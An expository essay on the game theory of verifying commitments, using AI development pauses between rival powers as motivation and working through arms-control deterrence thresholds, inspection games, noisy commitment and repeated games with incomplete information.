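# Cheap verification of commitments between powerful agents: what can be checked and what must stay private

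## What it takes to check a promise

Verification is any procedure one party uses to find out whether another is keeping a commitment, meaning a promise about its own conduct that others can act on. Auditors verify company accounts, international inspectors visit nuclear plants, and since the Cold War the great powers have verified some of the limits on each other's weapons. Researchers now ask whether verification could also work for artificial intelligence (AI), where rival states and companies might all gain by slowing down but each has reason to fear slowing down alone.

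How hard a promise is to check depends largely on the relationship between the prover, which must show that it kept the promise, and the verifier, which checks. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) compares a parent who wants to know whether a child has brushed its teeth with a government that wants to know whether a nuclear-armed enemy is honouring a treaty. The parent can just look. The government has to work from information that may be incomplete and sensitive, and that the enemy may be deliberately hiding. When the prover and verifier are rivals, the verifier would like to see everything, but the prover has good reasons to show very little.

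### Why a bare promise fails

The standard game theory puzzle for this situation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tested it on two colleagues in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two robbers in separate cells, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) replaces the robbers with two AI powers, A and B, each of which can pause its program or secretly advance it. In each cell of the table below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

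| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. The two powers split control evenly unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each power's payoff is the value it would get, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus 0.8 for advancing or 0.2 for pausing. So two powers that pause get 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each, while a lone advancer gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan offers these inputs as illustrations, not estimates, and the dilemma depends only on the order of the four payoffs.

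If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better for A either way, and B can reason the same way. So both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

The bottom right cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can do better by changing only its own choice (Nash 1951, *Non-Cooperative Games*). An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. The mutual pause is not an equilibrium, because either power could raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by breaking the pause while the other keeps it.

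A mutual promise to pause doesn't by itself change the payoffs in the table, so it gives neither power a reason to behave differently. A check can change them. If B discovers A's secret advance in time and restarts its own program, A gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Gan finds that even then, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, so a check makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article on rivalry between states, includes among the conditions for cooperation that each side expects the other to cooperate.

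### Seeing, proving, punishing

People often call an agreement unverifiable when they mean something else, such as that nobody can see the relevant conduct. A missile silo is large, stays put and shows up on satellite images, but a fermentation tank may hold beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an outsider will struggle to tell which. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes this contrast from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe.

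A party may also see a violation clearly but be unable to prove it to anyone else. Economists who study contracts call such conduct observable but not verifiable. "Verify" has a narrower sense here than in arms control, because it requires convincing a court or some other third party. One example from the contract literature is a university teacher's effort, which colleagues can judge reasonably well but supposedly could not prove in court. Lind and Nyström (2007), in *"Observable" and "verifiable"*, doubt that the distinction is so firm. They argue that the head of department must have inferred the effort from something, such as new handouts or good student evaluations, and could have arranged beforehand to preserve the evidence, using computer log files and cameras on the premises if necessary. On their view, the parties choose how provable a fact will be when they draw up the contract,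 by weighing the cost of proof against its benefit.

Between states, the third party is usually an ally whose support the accuser needs. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to make its case, and many allies concluded that they could not trust American evidence. Roberts also notes that a government may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to accept it and have to join in the punishment.

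Enforcement, which is what happens to a violator after detection, is separate from verification. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. He had little faith in world opinion because, as he wrote a year later, its memory is so short. Rivals with no court above them can always penalize a violation by abandoning the agreement themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of what AI chips with built-in safeguards could do for treaties, treats this immediate withdrawal as a possible source of stability.

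A promise that everyone can see, prove and enforce may still be a bad bargain. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims that governments pursue through such agreements: disarmament, stability and advantage over an opponent. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. Japan could check the others' compliance by counting ships, but that could not settle whether it should have signed. A limit on the computing power used to train an AI model could also be a bad bargain because, as Daley points out, better algorithms could let a developer comply and still build what the limit was supposed to prevent.

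### When cheating stops paying

How good does a check have to be? Set the payoff from keeping the promise at zero. A cheat that escapes notice gains *g*. A cheat that gets caught ends up worse off than if it had complied, by an amount *L*. If the detection probability, the chance that the verifier notices the violation before it pays off, is *p*, then the expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*.

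The expected gain from cheating falls to zero when *p* = *g* / (*g* + *L*), where *p* is the chance of being caught, *g* is the gain from cheating undetected, and *L* is the loss if caught. Above that threshold, the cheat expects to lose. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state under arms inspection. With *g* = 3 and *L* = 9, the threshold is one quarter. A verifier that misses three violations out of four can still deter them all, provided the prover weighs gains and losses by their odds and knows roughly what those odds are.

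The same formula applies to ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, another of Avenhaus's cases. A passenger who rides without a ticket saves the fare if not caught and loses the fine minus the fare if caught. The required inspection rate is therefore the fare divided by the fine, so if the fine is twenty times the fare, inspectors need to check one trip in twenty.

In Gan's arms race, *g* is 0.7 (3.2 less 2.5) and *L* is 1.5 (2.5 less 1.0), which gives a threshold of about 32%. Detection at that rate is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a power that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. A government that could not survive one successful breakout would therefore want a much higher detection probability.

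The analysis so far assumes a prompt response. Suppose the penalty of 9 falls only after the cheat has taken its gain of 3. The net loss is then 6, and the threshold rises from one quarter to one third. If the delay also shrinks the penalty to 4, say because allies have lost interest, the net loss is 1 and the verifier needs to catch three violations in four. A penalty of 3 would only cancel the gain, so *L* would be zero and even certain detection would leave the cheat no worse off than an honest party. If the response comes too late to hurt, the cheat keeps its whole gain whether or not it is caught, and no detection probability can deter it. In Gan's example, the weaker power could secretly catch up in 8.6 months, starting a year into a pause, so a rival that discovered the cheating after ten months would already have been overtaken.

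When the only penalty for cheating is a return to the race, *L* in the formula is whatever the agreement was worth to the cheat, so a party that expected little from the agreement has little to lose by breaking it. Iklé worried that merely restoring the situation from before an agreement would deter few cheats, who could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". That is right if the cheat compares being caught with having no agreement, but a cheat who is caught is still worse off than if it had kept the agreement.

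### What a check costs

Money is the easiest cost to see, and it is limited because no party will pay more for checks than it gains from the agreement (1.5 in Gan's table). It is harder to judge whether the money is well spent. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors. But Avenhaus observes that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines.

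Violations may be found late because thorough inspections tend to be rare. Avenhaus models a facility where one full inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, while lighter inspections during the year may miss it but can catch it sooner. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses "critical time" for the longest inspectors can take to find a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. That time may be short for AI. Daley writes that a check provides "information, not a warning" if it uncovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model.

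False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce what a party loses by breaking its promise. Suppose that a check wrongly accuses an honest party one time in ten, and that each accusation lowers its payoff by 6. Keeping the promise is then worth −0.6 instead of zero, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 25% to 30%. Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspector to announce credibly, in advance, the false-alarm rate it will accept, and to pick the rate at which the other side is just willing to comply. Demanding evidence that is never ambiguous would be a mistake. O'Neill, in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, notes that a better system makes cheating less likely, so when suspicious evidence turns up, the inspector has more reason to trust the instruments but also more reason to think the other side innocent.

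The remaining drawback of a check is collateral information, meaning whatever it reveals beyond the fact in question. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two countries disagreed about other things too, but Daley stresses that the number mattered because each visit offered both assurance and an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

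Between powerful rivals, the risk of exposing secrets often outweighs the other drawbacks of inspection. A second look can clear up a false alarm, and a budget can absorb the price of a visit, but the prover cannot take back a secret once the party best placed to exploit it has learned it. As Daley says, the prover must also consider what a rival might one day infer from stored data using better tools. Fixing the other drawbacks tends to increase this risk, because faster inspections, second looks and higher detection probabilities usually require more access. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Cryptographers have a partial solution in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

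### What the prover has to show

How difficult and intrusive it is to check a promise depends a good deal on the kind of promise. The easiest thing to show is that somebody did something. For example, a courier who promises to deliver a parcel collects a signature at the door. The signature is enough to prove delivery, the courier is eager to produce it, and nobody has to open the parcel.

Checking that a declared stock is below a limit is fairly easy, but it doesn't rule out an undeclared stock. An airline can weigh a suitcase without learning what is inside, but the weight doesn't include what the passenger has in their coat pockets. Similarly, a verifier can count declared missiles or computer chips, but can trust the count as a total only to the extent that it is confident there are no others.

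That confidence concerns an absence, which is much harder to establish. Suppose a school kitchen promises parents it contains no peanuts. One peanut disproves the claim, but to prove it an inspector has to look wherever a peanut could be, and so sees everything else in the kitchen too. A cheat will pick the cupboard that inspectors are least likely to open. For this reason *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts a whole regime's chance of detecting a violation at roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors have a 90% chance of finding peanuts in each of nine cupboards and a 10% chance in the tenth, their chance of catching a cheat is about 10%. The deterrence condition doesn't require proof, only a search good enough that hiding something even in its weakest spot isn't worth the risk.

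An inspection today cannot settle whether someone will keep a promise to follow a rule later. Suppose a delivery firm promises that its vans will keep to the speed limit all next year. The verifier can keep checking the vans' speed, or it can ask the firm to fit speed limiters and instead check whether they work and whether a driver could remove them.

Sincerity is the hardest thing to verify. A friend who apologises for always being late may mean it or may only want to end the argument, and arriving on time next week is consistent with both. States' intentions are no easier to judge, and Roberts concludes from four decades of arms control that some states entered into commitments intending to cheat. But the deterrence condition does not depend on sincerity. A state that faces a detection probability above *g* / (*g* + *L*) has reason to comply whatever it intended when it signed, as long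 as *g* and *L* do not change.

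## How the cost of looking changes what a promise is worth

The deterrence condition takes the detection probability as given. In practice, a verifier has to decide whether to look and then whether to believe what it sees, and both decisions depend on how much it already trusts the prover. Several economists have found that this dependence can make a promise worthless even when checking it takes few resources and is almost perfectly accurate.

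An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy that knows this may prefer not to fight. Burning the bridge doesn't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. Thomas Schelling discussed the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that binding oneself helps only if the other side can see it. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) recall in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, economists later used commitment to explain a range of subjects, including trade subsidies and where firms locate. Many of these economists' models assumed that later players see earlier moves perfectly and for free.

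### A signal that is almost always right

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, dropped the assumption of perfect observation. In his example, a leader moves first and a follower moves second, and each chooses between S and C, named after the economists Stackelberg and Cournot. The table shows the payoffs as Turocy (2016) gives them in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, with the leader's first in each cell.

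| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two choose at the same time, the leader prefers C whatever the follower does, since it then gets 6 instead of 5, or 4 instead of 3. The follower expects this and also plays C, so both get 4.

If the leader moves first and the follower sees its move, the follower will answer S with S, because 2 beats 1, and C with C, because 4 beats 3. The leader therefore gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it picks S. Being able to commit is worth 1 to it.

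Suppose instead that the follower watches through an instrument that reports the wrong move one time in a hundred. If the leader were certain to play S in equilibrium, the follower would know that any report of C was an error and would play S anyway. But a leader whose follower always plays S does better by playing C and gets 6, so the leader cannot be certain to play S in equilibrium. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to play C, with the follower ignoring any report of S. The leader then gets 4, the same as if the follower could not see the move at all. The same reasoning applies if the instrument errs one time in a million.

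This happens even when the follower also benefits from the commitment. In the original game, the follower is better off when the commitment fails (it gets 4 instead of 2). If we add 3 to both of the follower's payoffs in the top row, the committed outcome is worth 5 to each player, which makes it more like a promise of restraint that both sides want kept. The follower's best replies don't change, so the noise does just as much damage.

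The follower's complete trust undermines the commitment. The follower is so certain of the leader's innocence that no report can change its mind, so the leader has no reason to stay innocent. This is an extreme case of O'Neill's point about ambiguous evidence.

### Paying to look

A fee for looking can have the same effect as noise. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) models a follower that can see the leader's move perfectly, but only if it pays. A follower that is certain the leader has played S has no reason to pay, so it doesn't look, and an unwatched leader plays C. As with noise, the size of the fee makes no difference as long as neither player randomizes.

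*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in mixed strategies (where a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities), which comes close to the committed outcome when the noise is small. With an instrument that is 99% accurate, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A report of C is then equally likely to mean that the leader played C or that the instrument made a mistake. This leaves the follower indifferent between its two replies, and it answers a report of C with C about half the time, just often enough to stop the leader from playing C more.

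The payoffs in the table above determine how much of the commitment survives as the instrument gets worse.

| Accuracy of the signal | Leader's chance of playing S | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.00 |
| 99% | 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.88 |
| 75% | up to 75% | 4.50 |
| 50% to 75% | 0% | 4.00 |

Turocy computed every equilibrium of the game and found the cut-off at 75%. Above it, the game also has the equilibrium in which both play C, and a third in which the leader seldom plays S.

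The version with a fee also has a mixed equilibrium. When the fee is 0.1, the leader plays S nine times in ten, and the follower looks half the time and plays S when it hasn't looked. One look in ten reveals C and lets the follower get 4 instead of 3, so looking gains it 0.1 on average, which equals the fee. The leader gets 5 from S. From C it gets 6 if the follower isn't looking and 4 if it is, which also averages 5, so the commitment keeps its full value to the leader.

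The follower looks half the time because that is the deterrence threshold from the earlier formula, *g* / (*g* + *L*). The leader gains 1 by cheating unseen (6 minus 5) and loses 1 if seen (5 minus 4). The fee doesn't affect this threshold. If the fee doubled to 0.2, the follower would still look half the time, but the leader would play C twice as often. In this equilibrium, a lower fee therefore reduces cheating without increasing how often the follower checks.

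It is harder to say which equilibrium real players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how rational players choose among equilibria selects the one near the committed outcome. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied what players would learn over many rounds and found less support for commitment. In one class of learning processes, players in a finite population drift towards actions with higher payoffs and very occasionally experiment. They end up at the no-commitment outcome in the long run if the population is larger than one divided by the error rate, which means more than 100 players for an error rate of 1%. Only one of the processes Oechssler and Schlag studied always led to commitment, and they thought it required unrealistically good information.

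The theoretical results are weaker with more than two players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, except for special payoffs, at least one outcome possible with perfect observation remains approximately possible when observation is slightly noisy.

### When the leader cannot be unpredictable

Randomizing may not help a leader that can choose from a continuous range of actions. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) studied contests, in which two sides spend money or effort to win a prize. In a simple case, each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending, and the prize is worth 12 to the leader and 8 to the follower. If they choose at the same time, the leader spends 2.88, the follower spends 1.92, and the leader's expected payoff is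 4.32. If the follower can see the leader's spending for free, the leader spends 4.50. This discourages the follower, which spends only 1.50, and the leader's expected payoff rises to 4.50.

Now suppose the follower has to pay to see what the leader spends. If it expects the leader to spend 4.5, it won't pay to check and will just spend 1.5. The leader can then cut its spending to about 2.74 unseen and expect a net payoff of about 5.01. But the follower can predict that too, so the leader ends up back at 2.88 and the follower at 1.92.

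In Bagwell's game the leader could give the follower a reason to look by being slightly unpredictable. Here it can't, because whatever the follower does, exactly one level of spending is best for the leader, and the follower can work it out without looking. Morgan and Várdy prove that commitment is worth nothing in any equilibrium of such a contest, however small the fee for looking. This remains true if the sides can choose who goes first, and if each learns for free that the other has acted but not how much it has spent. They think lobbying is often like this, since it may be obvious that a rival group has been active, but finding out how active takes research. Their later paper, *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), extends the result to standard models of firms that compete on quantity or price.

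They found the opposite for what they call tournaments, in which the follower can pay to see how well the leader's effort turned out. In a long jump, for example, a rival's distance depends partly on luck, so it is worth knowing even if the rival's effort was entirely predictable. If the fee is small enough, the follower looks and the commitment keeps its full value. By the same logic, a government that was certain how much a rival spent on missiles would still pay to learn whether the latest one worked.

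### Why a little doubt helps

All the results against commitment assume that the follower is certain what the leader will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer consider this assumption harsh, and much depends on it. Suppose the leader in Bagwell's game plays C 2% of the time for reasons the follower cannot predict, while the instrument still errs 1% of the time. A report of C is now right about two times in three, so the follower acts on it. A leader that is free to choose then gets 4.98 on average from S and 4.02 from C, so commitment is worth almost as much to the leader as it was under perfect observation.

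In this game, the follower has reason to act on a report of C only if its doubt about the leader exceeds the instrument's error rate. If the leader strayed only 0.5% of the time, a report of C would be wrong two times in three, and the follower would be right to ignore it. So the more accurate the instrument, the less suspicion the follower needs before it takes a bad report seriously.

Such doubt could have several sources. The leader may make mistakes in carrying out its plan. According to Oechssler and Schlag, an earlier paper by Adolph showed that commitment regains its value in this case. The leader may also know something about its own situation that the follower does not, as in Maggi's *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999). Then the follower may know what each kind of leader would do without knowing which kind it faces. Morgan and Várdy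 get the same result by assuming that players are not fully rational and choose better actions more often, but not always. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to act on a signal that is usually right.

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models a country that doesn't know whether its partner will always violate a treaty, always comply, or comply only if it fears detection. The country may do best not to verify at all, depending on how likely each possibility is, because checks can deter only the third kind of partner.

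Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that if a follower is free to ignore what it sees, or not to look, commitment is valuable to the leader only when the information is valuable to the follower. In Bagwell's game, however, the leader can benefit even when the information is worth nothing to the follower. In the mixed equilibrium with a 99% accurate signal, the leader gets 4.99, while the follower gets 2.01 on average, exactly what it would get if it played S whatever the signal. For the leader to benefit, the follower only has to act sometimes on a report that the leader did not play S, even if it gains nothing by doing so.

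The way a check fails also matters. Suppose the follower sees either the leader's true move or nothing. Because it never receives a false report, it has no reason to dismiss evidence of C. With Bagwell's payoffs, the leader will commit to S without randomizing as long as the follower sees its move at least half the time, which is the same threshold as for deterrence. A check that often reveals nothing but is never wrong can therefore support a firm commitment in a case where a check that is wrong 1% of the time cannot.

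This only works if the follower is forced to observe or has a reason to, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer stress. If each look lowered its payoff, a follower that was sure of S would stop looking. A verifier could thus make the other side's promise more reliable by promising to keep checking even when it expects to find nothing.

### Few inspections, many dates

Inspection games are models of how a verifier should use a limited number of checks against someone who may be trying to evade them. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) explain in *Inspection Games over Time* that this possibility of evasion distinguishes them from quality control, where nobody plans the defects to avoid detection. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field grew out of the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

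An early example is Melvin Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), which considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The other party, the inspectee, can violate the agreement at most once. It sees each inspection as it happens, and an inspection always catches a violation in the same period. The inspector loses 1 if it misses a violation and gains 1 if it catches one, and the inspectee's payoffs are the reverse. The table shows the inspector's payoffs from the choices in the first period.

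| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −1 | 1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because the inspector has used its only inspection, so the inspectee can safely violate in the second period. The entry below it is 0 because the inspector can still inspect in the second period, so the inspectee will behave.

If the inspectee could predict when the inspector would inspect, it would violate in the other period, so the inspector has to randomize. Let *x* be the probability that the inspector inspects in the first period. Its expected payoff is *x* − (1 − *x*), or 2*x* − 1, if the inspectee violates at once, and −*x* if the inspectee complies at first. The two are equal when *x* = 1/3, and the inspector's expected payoff is then −1/3 whatever the inspectee does. By a similar calculation, the inspectee violates in the first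 period one time in three. It gets away with a violation in four cases out of nine, gets caught in one, and complies throughout in the other four.

The inspector saves its inspection for the second period two times out of three but never catches a violation there, because an inspectee that has waited until then violates only if it saw the inspection take place in the first period. The inspectee therefore benefits from being able to observe past inspections. If the inspector could hide whether it had already inspected, it could choose the period by tossing a coin. A violation would then be equally likely to succeed or fail, so the inspectee would do no better by cheating than by complying, and the inspector's expected loss would fall from 1/3 to zero. Avenhaus and Krieger associate hidden inspections with instruments and remote surveillance, and observable ones with site visits.

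Longer games can be solved one period at a time. Let *V*(*n*, *m*) be the inspector's expected payoff with *n* periods and *m* inspections left. If the inspectee complies in the current period, the game continues with one period fewer, and with one inspection fewer if the inspector has used one. Putting these continuation values into the left column of the table and solving as before gives

*V*(*n*, *m*) = [*V*(*n* − 1, *m*) + *V*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)] / [2 + *V*(*n* − 1, *m*) − *V*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)].

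The calculation starts from a value of −1 when no inspections are left and 0 when there is an inspection for every period. For three periods and one inspection, the formula combines *V*(2, 1) = −1/3 and *V*(2, 0) = −1 to give −1/2.

Dresher also found a direct formula, which von Stengel (2014) generalizes in *Recursive Inspection Games*. If *B*(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things out of *n*, then

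*V*(*n*, *m*) = −*B*(*n* − 1, *m*) / [*B*(*n*, 0) + *B*(*n*, 1) + … + *B*(*n*, *m*)].

For ten periods the formula gives the following values.

| Inspections in ten periods | Inspector's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.82 |
| 3 | −0.48 |
| 5 | −0.20 |
| 7 | −0.04 |

Inspecting in half the periods removes about four fifths of the expected loss, and the last few inspections add very little.

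Von Stengel also lets the inspectee violate several times, for rewards that may differ. For example, a state might steal nuclear material in stages and gain most from the theft that gives it enough for a bomb. An inspector can't know how many thefts it has already missed. It doesn't need to know if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, because the best inspection probabilities then don't depend on past violations.

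An inspector may also have to divide its effort between sites. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study motivated by the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, finds that the best division depends on whether extra effort brings increasing or diminishing returns. For example, an inspector might have four days for two sites. If two days at a site give a 20% chance of finding a violation and four days give 60%, the inspector should spend all four days at one site chosen at random, which makes the chance 30% at each site instead of 20%. If two days give 50% and four days give 70%, it should spend two days at each site, because choosing one at random would give only a 35% chance at each.

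### Public odds and secret dates

In Dresher's game, the inspector gains by catching a violation. A real treaty inspector would usually prefer that no violation occur. Michael Maschler added this preference to the model in 1966 and found that the inspector can gain by announcing its inspection probabilities in advance.

The two-period game shows why. The inspectee still gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. The inspector now gets −1 for a missed violation, −1/2 for a caught one and 0 if the inspectee complies throughout. The inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, because that probability depends on the inspectee's payoffs. But the inspectee now violates in the first period with probability 2/3. Catching a violation is worth less to the inspector than before, so it is willing to use its inspection early only if a violation is likely. The inspector's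 expected payoff is −2/3.

Now suppose the inspector can bind itself to inspect in the first period with a probability just above one third, and the inspectee knows this. Violating at once is then slightly worse for the inspectee than waiting, so it complies in the first period. About one time in three, it sees the inspection happen and violates safely in the second period. Otherwise it complies throughout. The announcement halves the inspector's expected loss, raising its payoff to about −1/3. The inspector never catches a violation, and the inspectee does about as well as before.

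The inspector must not announce the date itself. An inspectee that knew the date would simply violate in the other period.

| What the inspectee knows beforehand | Inspector's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The date of the inspection | −1 |
| Neither the date nor any binding odds | −2/3 |
| Binding odds, but not the date | about −1/3 |

Von Stengel shows that the same pattern holds for any number of periods and inspections. The inspector uses the same probabilities as it would without an announcement, and the inspectee complies as long as any inspections remain.

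The inspector now has a promise to keep, but once the inspectee is complying in the first period, an early inspection only uses up the inspector's one chance, and the inspector would do better to save it. If the inspectee suspects this, the announcement loses its effect. Much like Bagwell's leader, the inspector has a commitment that works only if the other side can see it. Maschler's solution was a "roulette wheel", or any other random device whose odds the inspectee can verify.

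The two sides could use cards to choose the inspection period at random. They could mark 34 cards "first period" and 66 "second period", check them together and seal them in identical envelopes. The inspectee picks an envelope, both sides sign it, and the inspector opens it in private. At the end of the year the inspector shows the card, and the inspectee can confirm that the inspection took place in the period marked on it. The odds are public from the start, and the chosen period has to stay secret only until the inspectee can no longer exploit knowing it.

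Even with binding odds, the inspector loses about 1/3, because the inspectee can see when the quota has run out. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. If the inspector drew separately for each period, with a probability just above one half, the chance of detection would always be above the threshold, and the inspectee would have no reason to cheat in either period. The average number of inspections would barely rise, but about a quarter of years would have two visits and about a quarter would have none. A government that insists on a fixed maximum, as both sides did in 1963 when they argued over three or seven visits a year, gives up some of this deterrence in exchange for knowing how many visits to expect.

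## When checking reveals too much: models of secrecy and arms races

In the inspection games above, a visit uses up part of the inspector's quota but does not harm an honest inspectee. The Soviet negotiators of 1963 also worried about what else the visitors might see. A model of this worry has to specify what extra information a check reveals and what the other side could do with it. Under some assumptions, secrecy destroys an agreement that both sides want. Under others, it discourages a weak state from arming or makes a dangerous race a little safer.

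### How much to show an opponent

The oldest model of the problem came out of the Geneva disarmament talks of the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating cuts in their nuclear arsenals, but neither knew how many weapons the other had, and the number each side kept mattered more than the number it destroyed. Robert Aumann recalls in the *Foreword* to Sorin and Zamir's *Repeated Games* (2015) that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm, whether game theory could help. Aumann and Michael Maschler, who also worked out the announced inspection odds described earlier, studied whether one side could infer the size of the other's arsenal from its tactics in previous rounds. Their work is collected in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995).

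In Aumann and Maschler's basic model, two players play the same game repeatedly, and whatever one wins the other loses. The informed player knows which of several possible games they are playing. The uninformed player initially knows only the probability of each, but it sees every move. So whenever the informed player acts on its knowledge, it gives some of that knowledge away.

How much this matters depends on the game. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives the payoffs of two small games with opposite answers. The first could describe a poacher who knows which of two woods holds the deer. Each night he enters one wood and the warden guards one. He gets a deer, worth 1, if he enters the wood that holds them while the warden is in the other. In the morning the warden can tell from his tracks which wood he entered, but not whether he caught anything.

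Suppose a poacher knows which of two woods has deer and the warden does not. If the poacher always goes to that wood, he may do well on the first night, but the warden then learns from his tracks where the deer are and guards that wood every night, so the poacher gets nothing more. If he instead chooses a wood by coin toss each night, the warden learns nothing from his tracks. The poacher is then in the right wood half the time, and a warden who is guessing is in the other wood on half of those nights, so the poacher averages a quarter of a deer per night indefinitely.

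Now let *p* be the probability the warden assigns to the deer being in the east wood. A poacher who ignores what he knows can secure *p*(1 − *p*) per night, whichever wood the warden guards, by entering the east wood with probability 1 − *p* and the west wood otherwise. If the warden guards the west wood, the poacher succeeds when he goes east and the deer are there, with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*. If the warden guards the east wood, the poacher succeeds when he goes west and the deer are there, with probability *p* × (1 − *p*).

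The second game could describe an army that supplies a garrison across one of two bridges. The army knows which bridge is strong enough to withstand shelling. The enemy doesn't, and shells one bridge a day. The army loses a convoy, worth 1, if it uses the weak bridge on a day when the enemy is shelling it. If the army ignored its knowledge, it would average −*p*(1 − *p*) per day, where *p* is now the enemy's belief that the strong bridge is the northern one. But it can use the strong bridge every day and lose nothing. The enemy soon learns which bridge is strong, but gains nothing from knowing, because shelling that bridge has no effect.

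Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both games and everything in between. Let *u*(*p*) be what the informed player can secure per round by ignoring its knowledge when the other side's belief is *p*. Now imagine a string stretched tightly over the graph of *u*. The height of the string at *p* is the concavification of *u*, or cav *u*(*p*), and a patient informed player can secure exactly that much per round on average. When there are two possible games, it can be written as

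cav *u*(*p*) = the largest value of *w* × *u*(*p*₁) + (1 − *w*) × *u*(*p*₂),

where *w* is a probability and the two beliefs average out to the original one, so that *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂ = *p*.

The poacher's graph is a dome, and the string follows it all the way across, so he can do no better than ignore what he knows. The army's graph is zero at both ends and dips in between, so the string runs straight from one end to the other, above the graph. To reach the string, the army has to move the enemy's belief to one end or the other, which means revealing everything.

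In the first half of the proof, the informed player sends signals that are more likely in one game than in the other. By choosing the odds, it can move its opponent's belief from *p* to either *p*₁ or *p*₂, for any two values that average out to *p*. If it ignores its knowledge from then on, it gets *u*(*p*₁) or *u*(*p*₂). The second half shows that it can't do better in the long run, because a belief that has to stay between 0 and 1 can't keep making large unpredictable moves. Once the belief has settled, the informed player is in effect no longer using its knowledge. According to Sorin, the extra gain per round from exploiting the opponent's initial ignorance is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as long halves this limit.

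In a third game of Renault's, the informed player does better by revealing part of what it knows than by revealing everything or nothing. An opponent who is sure which game it is playing can hold the informed player to zero, and so can one who thinks the two games equally likely, though the two use different replies. If the informed player sends a signal that is right three times in four, neither reply works as well, and the informed player gets 1 per round. The table gives the informed player's long-run average in each game when the two possibilities start out equally likely.

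| Game | Reveals nothing | Reveals everything | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poacher | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4, by revealing nothing |
| Convoy | −1/4 | 0 | 0, by revealing everything |
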